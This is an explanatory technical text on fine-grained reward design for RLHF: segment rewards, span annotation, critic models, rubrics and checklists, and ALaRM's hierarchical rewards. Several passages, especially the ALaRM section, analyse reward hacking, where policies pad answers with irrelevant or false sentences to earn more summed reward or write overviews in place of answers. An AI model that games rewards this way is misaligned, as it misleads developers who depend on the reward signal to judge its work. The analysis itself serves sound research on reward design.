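$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here k runs over the reward models and j over the segments that model k scores. $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment j, so each score arrives when its segment ends. The weight $w_k$ sets how much category k counts, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole response, the formula becomes the standard RLHF reward.

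Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. In the earlier answer of four 20-token sentences, only the third is false. If the answer has no commas and the reward models make no mistakes, the policy gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 at both token 20 and token 40, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at token 60, and 0.8 plus 0.3 times the completeness score at token 80.

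The formula sums segment scores instead of averaging them, so the number of segments affects the total. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas adds 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 if the factuality model marks it as correct, so padding an answer with such sentences raises its total. If a comma splits the sentence into two irrelevant segments, it adds 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The relative weights therefore affect how long the answers become.

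### Detoxification: the same total, paid earlier

In their detoxification experiment, Wu and colleagues changed only where the reward was placed. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentences from the web that tend to provoke offensive text, and rewards from Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 and was trained on millions of human toxicity labels.

Let $P_j$ be the toxicity score after j of the n sentences. The overall reward is $1 - P_n$, and the reward for sentence j is $P_{j-1} - P_j$. When the sentence rewards are added, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels:

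$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (P_{j-1} - P_j) = P_0 - P_n = (1 - P_n) - (1 - P_0).$$

$P_0$ is the score before the policy writes anything, so the two totals differ by $1 - P_0$, which is the same for every continuation of a given prompt.

Sentence rewards change which tokens are penalized. Suppose the first sentence raises the score from 0.05 to 0.60 and the second lowers it to 0.50. The overall reward is 0.50, and without a value model it applies to the tokens of both sentences. Each sentence's own reward is the amount by which it lowers the score, which is −0.55 for the first and +0.10 for the second. A token in the second sentence is then followed only by the +0.10 reward, so it is no longer penalized for the first sentence.

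| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Overall reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The results are averages over three training runs, and toxicity is the worst score among four samples per prompt. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The overall reward reduced toxicity by about a third and made the text less fluent, while the sentence rewards reduced toxicity by more than half and left fluency almost unchanged.

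The training settings also differed, which weakens the comparison a little. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both versions and picked ones that gave similar perplexity, with a KL weight β of 0.3 for the overall reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They also found that a lower β reduces toxicity, so some of the gap could come from the weaker penalty. But a lower β also made the text less fluent, and the policy with sentence rewards was more fluent, so the difference in β can't easily explain both results. Sentence rewards also take more computation, because the classifier has to score the text again after every sentence.

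### Question answering: three changes together

The second experiment used the QA-Feedback reward models and started from the T5-large policy trained on 1,000 written answers. The team ran RLHF on one copy with the overall-preference reward and on another with the three fine-grained rewards. For comparison, they also trained T5-large on written answers to all the training questions, without RLHF.

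Workers then marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. The fine-grained policy made fewer factual errors than the other three policies, and fewer relevance errors than the starting policy and the preference-trained one. Preference training had reduced factual errors but increased relevance errors compared with the starting policy. The fine-grained policy's answer was more complete than the preference-trained policy's on 39 questions (19.5%) and less complete on 19 (9.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance alone would rarely produce a margin this large.

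The workers also judged overall quality, which the preference-trained policy had been trained directly to improve. They preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the preference-trained policy's in 24.5% (49 wins). If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The fine-grained policy made fewer errors of the kinds the annotators had defined, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that people liked its answers more.

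The reward models' scores on the full test set show a similar pattern. These scores favour the fine-grained policy, which was trained on the same reward models, so they are more useful for comparing its three weightings with one another than for comparing it with other policies.

| Policy | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
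| Starting policy | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| All written answers, no RLHF | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

With the standard relevance weight of 0.3, the policy made no progress on relevance by this measure. Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer, more factual and more complete, but less relevant. This is consistent with how the reward is calculated, since a true, irrelevant sentence without commas earns 0.1 when the relevance weight is 0.4 and 0.3 when it is 0.2. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that the relevance reward discourages the policy from quoting background from the passages, and that quoting is the safest way to be both factual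 and complete. They present the weights as a way to adapt a model to users who want short or long answers.

The rewards also conflict during training. In the first 250 steps, relevance rose quickly and completeness fell, then both reversed, while factuality rose throughout. The team also removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large parts of the passages, sometimes repeating itself. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly but invented more, and the share of sentences that passed the factuality model fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on the development set. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

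Since placement, information and aspects all changed at once, the results can't show which of them helped. To isolate placement, the team would have needed to train another policy on the same three sets of scores, added together at the last token. The two RLHF policies also had different KL weights after tuning.

### Human marks since 2023

A study of machine translation comes closer to isolating the value of knowing where the errors are. Professional translators regularly mark error spans in the output of competing translation systems and grade each error as major or minor. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained a 602-million-parameter translation model on such marks without a reward model. Their method raises the probability of the text before the first error and lowers the probability of each error span. It ignores any correct text after the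 first error, because a better model wouldn't have made that error and so wouldn't be continuing from it.

For an error span the loss is $-\log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$, scaled by severity, where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the token probabilities in the span. The model can reduce that product by making any one of the tokens unlikely. Suppose a translation wrongly says "a blessing in disguise", and the tokenizer splits the last word into "dis" and "guise". The model can learn to avoid only "dis" and still treat "guise" as a good continuation after it. The exact boundaries of the highlight therefore matter less, which is useful when annotators disagree about them.

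The team compared this with a version that used the same annotations but ignored location, lowering the probability of the whole translation if it contained any error. For English to German, the version with locations was clearly better on both automatic measures (2.88 against 3.16 on MetricX, where lower is better, and 0.513 against 0.485 on COMET, where higher is better). For Chinese to English, the two versions were nearly equal. The version without locations is a crude baseline, though, because it penalized the whole translation when errors made up only 11–14% of it on average. Training on pairs ranked by their total error score, which is closer to ordinary preference learning, also did worse for English to German.

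CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) applied highlighting to a larger model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They asked four annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tick reasons from a list, and choose the better of two answers. The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. Reading two long answers carefully seems to take most of the time in either case, which fits Wu and colleagues' experience.

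CH-Wang's team had Llama rewrite its own answer, fixing one disliked span at a time, and then trained it to prefer each version to the one before it, rather than turning the highlights into segment rewards. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on the ordinary choices, which means it would win about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The model still reached 1620 when the team cut its training pairs to the same number as for ordinary choices, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gain. But the rewrites also gave the model better answers than those it had sampled, so the result supports asking people for specific criticism more than it supports dense rewards.

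In the same study, annotators agreed moderately on the overall choice (κ = 0.47) but negligibly on exact spans and reasons, which is a problem for training a segment reward model. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that they never asked annotators to mark every fault, so an unmarked passage doesn't mean the annotator approved of it. This does little harm when each highlight only triggers a rewrite. But Wu and colleagues' method treats an unmarked sub-sentence as a "no error" example, so every fault an annotator overlooked becomes a wrong label. Annotators who label data for that type of segment reward need instructions to check every part of the text.

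People can also name faults without locating them. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses, recorded whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and described the problem. The rewards built from these annotations add information about specific faults, but they still compare whole responses and don't place any reward earlier in the text.

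### Choosing the unit

Feedback on smaller units lets the policy learn more precisely. If a 20-token sentence contains a wrong three-token date, a sentence-level reward also penalizes the other 17 tokens. But the labels are only useful if annotators can agree on them, and measured agreement depends heavily on how a developer counts it.

Suppose two annotators both object to the false third sentence in the running example, but one highlights tokens 44 to 50 and the other highlights tokens 47 to 58. Their highlights don't match exactly. They share 4 tokens out of 7 and 12, which gives an F1 score of 0.42. F1 treats one person's highlights as correct and the other's as predictions, and combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of errors found. If any overlap counts as a match, F1 is 1, and at the sentence level the annotators agree completely. *Counting on Consensus* (2026),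 a guide to agreement measures, notes that F1 for spans usually counts only exact matches, so published scores can understate how much annotators agree.

Boundaries account for part of the disagreement in real data. In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators looking for false statements in fake news agreed much more on which pieces were false than on where each piece began and ended. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) reports higher matching scores for three kinds of passage after free spans were converted to whole sentences. A second measure, which covers the full text and corrects for chance, hardly changed. That measure differed widely between kinds of passage, with 0.88 for background facts and 0.45 for procedural history.

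Larger units can't fix disagreement about whether something is an error. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of human error marking on the same translations. Even when any overlap counted as a match, F1 was 0.51, and lower for minor errors (0.33) than for major ones (0.45). In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), agreement between two people marking errors in summaries was 0.28 to 0.34 on overlap alone, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the error type also had to match. Merging categories that annotators confuse, as Wu and colleagues did when they reduced five types to two, may help more in such cases than changing the unit.

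Labeling larger units can also produce agreement that is useless for a segment reward. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) found higher agreement on whole articles than on sentences. It pooled each annotator's sentence labels to form that person's article labels, so two people who marked different sentences for the same reason would agree about the article but disagree about those sentences. Similarly, if one annotator objected to the first sentence of an answer and another to the third, both would say that the answer has an error, but their agreement would not identify which sentence the policy should change. Chance agreement also rises if almost every long answer contains some fault.

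Smaller units are sometimes clearer to label. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, annotators gave each sentence one label, but a sentence could express one attitude openly and imply another. Annotators who focused on different meanings disagreed. An earlier study that labelled individual tokens found higher agreement among people, though the annotators and instructions may also have differed. Still, a unit that mixes two judgments is a poor choice at any size. Sub-sentences have a similar advantage for judging relevance, because one half of a sentence can answer the question while the other half is off topic.

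A developer can test this before paying for the full dataset. Two or more people mark spans in the same few hundred responses, with instructions to cover the whole text. The developer then converts the marks into labels for tokens, sub-sentences, sentences and whole responses, and calculates chance-corrected agreement for each aspect at each size. This needs no new annotation, because small marks always convert into larger units. The right unit is the smallest one at which annotators still agree on whether the fault is present, provided that the aspect makes sense at that size. Worked maths solutions are already divided into steps, so the step is a natural first unit to try. If annotators agree only about the whole response, as with completeness in QA-Feedback, that aspect should get a single score at the end.

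## Having a model judge each aspect with critiques and rubrics

Having people mark errors is expensive, and a reward model trained on their marks often works only for the task they annotated. A language model can do part of the annotation instead. In experiments from 2024, models marked good and bad passages much as Wu and colleagues' workers had. Since 2025, developers have more often given a model a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and had it score the whole response on each one.

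### Critics and editors

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, added a second language model, the critic, to ordinary PPO training. The critic's prompt describes the task and the errors to look for, gives a few examples (usually three), and ends with the policy's output and, optionally, its overall reward. The critic picks out good and bad spans. Each token in a good span gets +1 and each token in a bad span gets −1, and the reward at token t is

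$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{overall}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{critic}}.$$

When the task was to write text with a positive tone, the overall reward had a weight of 1 and the token-level rewards had a weight of 0.2. If a text had an overall reward of −2, each token in a bad span got −0.2 and the last token of the text got a further −2. The total span penalty for ten bad tokens therefore equaled the overall penalty.

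With GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, 59% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, against 43% with the overall reward alone. On Wu and colleagues' detoxification test, toxicity fell to 0.050, compared with 0.081 for their sentence rewards. When Cao and colleagues gave the critic's rewards to about the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the benefit disappeared, so it matters which tokens get the reward. But the control doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving rewards earlier, because the critic also added its own judgment of the text. In the detoxification task, the critic's rewards alone worked better than the overall reward.

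*TLCR* (Yoon and colleagues, 2024) starts from human preference pairs. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both answers, and rewrites the rejected answer with as few changes as possible to bring it closer to what people preferred. An edit-distance algorithm then finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions. Tokens GPT-4 removed or replaced become negative examples, tokens it put in become positive ones, and the rest are neutral. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict D, the probability that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. During PPO, each token's reward is 2D − 1.

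Suppose GPT-4 corrects a date from 1947 to 1957. The old date becomes a negative example and the new one a positive example. If the policy later writes a date with D = 0.1, that token gets a reward of −0.8, while a neutral "the" with D = 0.5 gets 0.

On MT-Bench, the resulting Llama-2-7B policy scored 5.04, against 4.68 for PPO with an overall reward and 4.89 for a version with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. GPT-4 both grades that benchmark and made the edits, so it may favour text that resembles its own. But five human annotators, choosing among four systems' answers to 100 prompts, gave TLCR 45% of their votes. Yoon and colleagues report that the small model classified 81.4% of test tokens correctly, as judged by GPT-4's edits. They collected no human labels for individual tokens.

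Both studies used policies that are weak by current standards, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Their basic idea, that a model can find faults it couldn't avoid when writing, carried over into work on rubrics.

### A rubric for one medical answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each question. A language model writes it from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria per question on average. It also labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the team converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (They word a pitfall positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that avoiding it earns the weight.) A judge model, gpt-4o-mini, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is

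$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer puts the full correction at 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table uses four of the seven criteria and two invented answers. Answer 1 explains the danger and recommends "150 to 300 mEq", while answer 2 recommends 150 mEq without saying why.

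| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1, judge A | Answer 1, judge B | Answer 2, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full amount | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why only part comes first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that the base deficit shows severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| Reward | | 2.7/3.0 = 0.90 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 |

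Judge A prefers answer 1 and judge B prefers answer 2. Their overall choices alone wouldn't tell a developer why they disagree. The rubric shows that they agree on three of the four criteria for answer 1 and on all four for answer 2. They disagree only on whether a range that starts at 150 counts as "about 150", and the developer can settle that by rewording the criterion.

Of the three changes that finer rewards can make, a rubric makes two. It adds information and divides quality into aspects, but it doesn't give rewards any earlier, because the criteria scores add up to one number for the finished answer. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) criticises rubric rewards for this and derives token rewards from the judge's internal computation.

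### What the rubric contributed

Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it give each answer a single score from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum. The comparison below uses the single-score version and tests the policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria.

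| What the judge received besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. The paper's headline gain of up to 31% on HealthBench is relative to a judge given neither, so it overstates what the rubric format contributes. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest question-specific rubric "significantly surpasses" the reference-answer baseline, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

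The weights seem to have mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Seemingly identical training set-ups scored 35.9% and 37.2% in separate comparisons, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Since the best version produced a single score and did as well without importance labels, the benefit probably came from telling the judge what to look for rather than from dividing the reward by aspect.

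Gpt-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned the judge's quirks would also have scored well. Multiple-choice science questions avoid this problem because they have known answers. On these questions, the gain over the judge with no extra material was up to 7%, again in relative terms.

### Checklists for instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to everyday requests, which usually come without a reference answer. Four smaller models write responses of varying quality. A larger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions and rates the importance of each from 0 to 100. Checklists written from the instruction alone did worse on two of the three benchmarks used to compare the two methods.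 Early policies learned to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the team added a general requirement to every checklist that the response address the request without straying.

The 72B model then judges each response by scoring it from 0 to 100 on every item. It does this 25 times, and the team averages the scores. Where code can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a given word, the program's result is averaged in too. The weighted scores determine which of two responses is better. The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

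Training with checklists improved the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all five benchmarks, which none of the alternatives did. The fairest comparison is with the same judge scoring each response 25 times without a checklist. On FollowBench, which measures how often a response meets every constraint in an instruction, training with that judge lowered the score from 71.4% to 70.3%. Training with checklists raised it to 75.3%, or 73.8% without the code checks. But training with Skywork, a conventional reward model, produced a policy that did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, winning 44.8% of comparisons, compared with 36.2% for checklists. The checklist method also needs far more computation. Scoring the training pairs took almost four days on eight H100 GPUs, though using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit.

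### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful once the policy meets most of its criteria, because the scores then barely differ. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several newer methods that update the criteria or the evaluator. EvoLM builds preference pairs from the policy's own outputs and looks for rubrics that help a frozen judge separate the better response from the worse one. Rubric-ARM learns both the criteria and how to combine them. DR Tulu trains research agents with rubrics that evolve along with them. Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

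Another method, RRD, refines coarse criteria and adjusts their weights for correlation. Overlap between criteria is a problem in the bicarbonate rubric, whose full version has one criterion for applying the formula and another for showing the steps. A correct calculation can therefore earn nearly a third of the available points (1.7 of 5.3).

Some newer work also trains without a stronger judge. *Grad2Reward* uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to judge each criterion as true or false, and a different, stronger model to grade the final test. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, ordinary rubric rewards led to a score of 65.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions. RuscaRL, which also uses the rubric to guide what the policy tries during training, reached 67.0.

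A judge of this kind may be biased towards its own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges recognise and favour their own text, and also favour other text they find familiar. GRPO reduces the effect of this bias because it compares responses from a single policy, so any bonus they all share cancels. A response that is more familiar to the judge than the others could still be scored too highly.

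### Consistent judges can be wrong together

Gunjal and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for the claim that rubrics make judgments more consistent. With a rubric, judges of every size more often scored a good medical answer above a deliberately damaged version of it, and the smallest judges improved most, though planted damage may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. They also claim that the choice of judge mattered less with rubrics. Policies trained with different judges scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without. The scores were higher with rubrics, but the range shrank only from 0.034 to 0.029.

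Averaging a judge's repeated scores, as in the checklist work, reduces random variation but not a consistent bias, such as a tendency to overrate confident answers. Adding human votes has the same limit. Using several different judges reduces this bias only if they don't all share it.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria make model judges agree more with people. They used existing rubrics and five judges from three companies. An editor model, without access to human labels, rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, clarifying the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's α between judges by 0.069. The judges' correlation with the expert ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037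 to 0.021. On medical conversations and on dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the researchers had set in advance.

Breaking the original rubric into a list of smaller criteria didn't help either. α fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on the medical conversations. These experiments show that a developer can't use agreement between judges as a substitute for checking the judges against people. They compare versions of a rubric without training a policy, so they don't show that rubrics are useless as rewards.

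Other studies find that agreement between judges and people depends heavily on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers. For task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but for two more subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of explanations for software failures, judges matched people on 74% to 88% of verdicts about causes and fixes, but on about 58% of verdicts about brevity. The people were never unanimous about brevity, so there may have been no single right verdict for the judges to match.

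The best result for rubrics comes from a more concrete task. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents investigate and repair hacked computer systems. A security expert graded a sample of the agents' work without seeing the verdicts of three judge models, and the quadratic-weighted κ between expert and judges was 0.94. Only one expert took part, so the study can't show whether other experts would have agreed. Still, the result supports the proponents' view that judges are reliable when a criterion describes something a reader can check.

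### Missing criteria and disputed weights

Even if every verdict is correct, a rubric's score won't reflect a quality that its criteria leave out. No criterion in the bicarbonate rubric covers repeat blood tests, so an answer that omits them loses no points, and every judge will agree on its score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a possible case of this in real data. On all seven sets of graded criteria, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. One tentative explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't include.

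One remedy is to have the judge score the whole answer, using the rubric as a guide, as in Gunjal's better-performing version. The judge can then consider faults that no criterion covers, but the developer can no longer see exactly how it reached the score. Longer rubrics cover more but give the policy more wording to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates this problem.

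People can also agree on every criterion and still prefer different answers because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two doctors both accept judge B's verdicts in the table. Answer 1 explains the danger but gives too wide a range, while answer 2 gives the right dose without an explanation. With weights of 1.0 for the dose and 0.7 for the explanation, answer 2 wins by 0.67 to 0.57. If one doctor is writing for students and swaps the weights, answer 1 wins by the same margin. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who differed over whether safety or keeping the person engaged comes first, might well have disagreed in this way. Making the dose a mandatory criterion, which an answer has to pass before anything else counts, would favor the doctor who gives the dose more weight.

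Proponents can reply that an ordinary reward model contains the same value judgments in a form that nobody can inspect. With explicit weights, a hospital and a medical school could use the same criteria but weight them differently. This is an advantage only if somebody sets the weights deliberately, and in both *Rubrics as Rewards* and the checklist work, a language model assigned each criterion's importance.

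The other reply is that a judge can train a good policy without predicting people's choices very accurately. Viswanathan and colleagues tested their checklist scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The scores were right on 71.4% of safety questions, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and were also less accurate on reasoning. Yet training on the checklist scores produced a better policy than training on Skywork's, as measured by instruction-following benchmarks. Lower overall accuracy is therefore a poor reason to reject checklists, but their 29% error rate on safety is too high to rely on them there. The team also says the method is no substitute for safety training.

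Before training, a developer can have several people and the judge score the same few hundred responses on each criterion. If people agree with each other but not with the judge, the criterion needs a better judge or human labels. If people disagree among themselves, clearer wording may help. Han and Kim also mention CalibratedRubric, which drops the criteria that judges can't apply consistently and moved the judges' scores closer to human labels on one benchmark. The human scorers should also say which responses they prefer overall. If they accept all the judge's verdicts on a pair of responses but prefer the one with the lower total score, either the weights are wrong for them or the rubric lacks something they care about.

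## Combining an overall reward with aspect rewards in a hierarchy

A developer who has an overall reward and several aspect rewards for the same response must turn them into one training signal. The usual way is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_0 R + \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Here R is the overall reward, $a_k$ is the score for aspect k, and the weights set how much each one counts. Some versions leave out the overall reward. Wu and colleagues, for example, used only three fine-grained rewards.

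In a weighted sum, a gain on one aspect can offset a loss on another. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for factuality and 0.3 for relevance, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2, so the policy learns to give up 0.4 of factuality for 0.5 of relevance. That trade may be acceptable in a list of travel tips but not in advice about a drug dose, and the same weights apply to both.

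Weights are also hard to choose. If one reward model's scores vary twice as much as another's, its aspect has twice the influence when the weights are equal. Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes that, but the signals are often correlated, so a developer has to tune all the weights together (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*).

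In theory, weighted sums can also miss some *Pareto-optimal* policies, which are policies that can't be improved on one reward without getting worse on another, according to work cited in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For example, if three policies have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), no weights that add up to 1 will select the third, because it always gets 0.45 and one of the other two always gets at least 0.5. This matters less for language models than it seems, since a policy that samples its answers can behave like the first policy half the time and like the second the other half, averaging 0.5 on both rewards. But half of its answers would then be harmful and the other half useless, so a policy can have a good average on every aspect without giving any good answers.

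A hierarchy limits such trades by giving some rewards priority over others.

### How ALaRM selects and combines rewards

ALaRM, a method by Lai and colleagues, starts with the overall reward and adds aspect rewards once the policy's answers are good. They expect the overall reward to be good enough to improve poor answers, but too noisy to guide the policy after that.

The developer starts by listing aspects that matter for the task. For long answers to questions, Lai and colleagues listed factuality, relevance and completeness, which they scored with the QA-Feedback reward models, and length in tokens. For translation from Spanish to English, they used software that measures grammar, readability and how clearly a text belongs to a given language.

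The team then had the policy generate two answers to every training prompt, one by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and one by sampling. For each aspect, they calculated the aspect–overall disagreement rate, which is how often the aspect reward and the overall reward gave different answers the higher score. Factuality had the lowest rate for question answering and grammar had the lowest for translation, so the team kept those two and dropped the rest.

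A low disagreement rate can be misleading if an aspect often gives both answers the same score. The paper doesn't count a tie on the aspect as a disagreement, so an aspect that ties on 60% of pairs can't disagree on more than 40%. Ties may well have lowered the rate for grammar, because the trained policies made only about one detected error per 80 tokens and the average translation had 37 tokens. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating the rate only on pairs where the aspect scores differ and reporting the share of ties separately. Comparing two sampled answers would also be sensible, since the policy learns from sampled answers during training.

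During training, the reward depends on a threshold τ:

$$r = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R < \tau \\ R + \sum_j \sigma(a_j) & \text{if } R \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

R is the score from an existing reward model, UltraRM-13B, rescaled so that the scores of the starting policy's sampled answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold was 0.6 for question answering and 0.5 for translation, and about 30% of those answers passed. The sigmoid σ, also used in the Bradley–Terry formula, turns $a_j$, the aspect score for segment j, into a number between 0 and 1. Because the added terms are always positive, every answer above the threshold gets a higher reward than any answer below it.

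With a threshold of 0.6 and a factuality score of +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, the rewards are:

| Overall reward | Sentence scores | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not used | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | +1, +1, −1, +1 | 0.7 + 0.73 + 0.73 + 0.27 + 0.73 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | The same, plus 0.27 | 3.43 |

### A reward for every extra sentence

The answer in the last row has one more false sentence than the answer above it and gets a higher reward. Even if the extra sentence lowered the overall reward from 0.7 to 0.61, the total would still be higher, at 3.34. Lai and colleagues don't discuss this incentive, but it follows from their formula. For scores near zero, σ(a) is roughly 0.5 + a/4, so the sigmoid adds about half a point for every sentence and keeps only about a quarter of the difference between a true sentence and a false one.

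The actual settings give different numbers but the same incentive. The factuality model gave +0.5 and −0.5, so a true sentence earned 0.62 and a false one 0.38. Two true sentences and three false ones would earn 2.38, more than the 1.87 for three true sentences. The overall reward had a weight of 5 and factuality had a weight of 1. The training command that Lai and colleagues released with their code also sets the factuality weight to 1. At those weights, an extra false sentence increases the total reward unless it lowers the overall reward by more than 0.08 standard deviations.

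For translation, the incentive applies to every token. The grammar tool gives −1 to an incorrect token and 0 to a correct one, which the sigmoid turns into 0.27 and 0.5. A 37-token translation with no grammar errors therefore earns 18.5 points for grammar, while one standard deviation of overall reward is worth 3. An unnecessary but grammatical token adds 0.5 points, as much as a sixth of that standard deviation.

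The policies exploited this only slightly. ALaRM's answers averaged 97.6 tokens, compared with 87.8 for a policy trained on the overall reward alone and 98.5 for one trained on a weighted sum. Training on factuality alone, without the sigmoid, produced the longest answers (116.8 tokens), probably because every true sentence still earned +0.5. ALaRM's translations were at most half a token longer than the others. But training was short, with about 30,000 sampled answers for question answering and 13,000 for translation. Longer training could lead to more padding.

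Averaging the sentence rewards instead of adding them would remove most of the incentive. The answer in the table's second row would then get 0.7 + 0.62 = 1.32, and the extra false sentence would lower its total to 1.25. Averages can also be exploited, since adding an obvious true statement raises the average of an answer that contains an error.

### Results over three training runs

Lai and colleagues used small policies: Wu and colleagues' T5-large starting policy for question answering, and mT5-base for translating speeches from the European Parliament. They trained each with three random seeds. The judge, gpt-3.5-turbo, compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as decided only if the same answer won both times. The table gives the share of decided pairs that ALaRM won, with the spread across seeds.

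| ALaRM compared with | Question answering, by judge | Question answering, by share of true sentences | Translation, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reward alone | 59.1% ± 1.9 | 55.6% ± 2.6 | 51.0% ± 1.7 |
| Weighted sum | 54.0% ± 5.9 | 55.4% ± 4.4 | 52.0% ± 3.1 |
| Selected aspect alone | 49.2% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 3.2 | 52.2% ± 2.1 |

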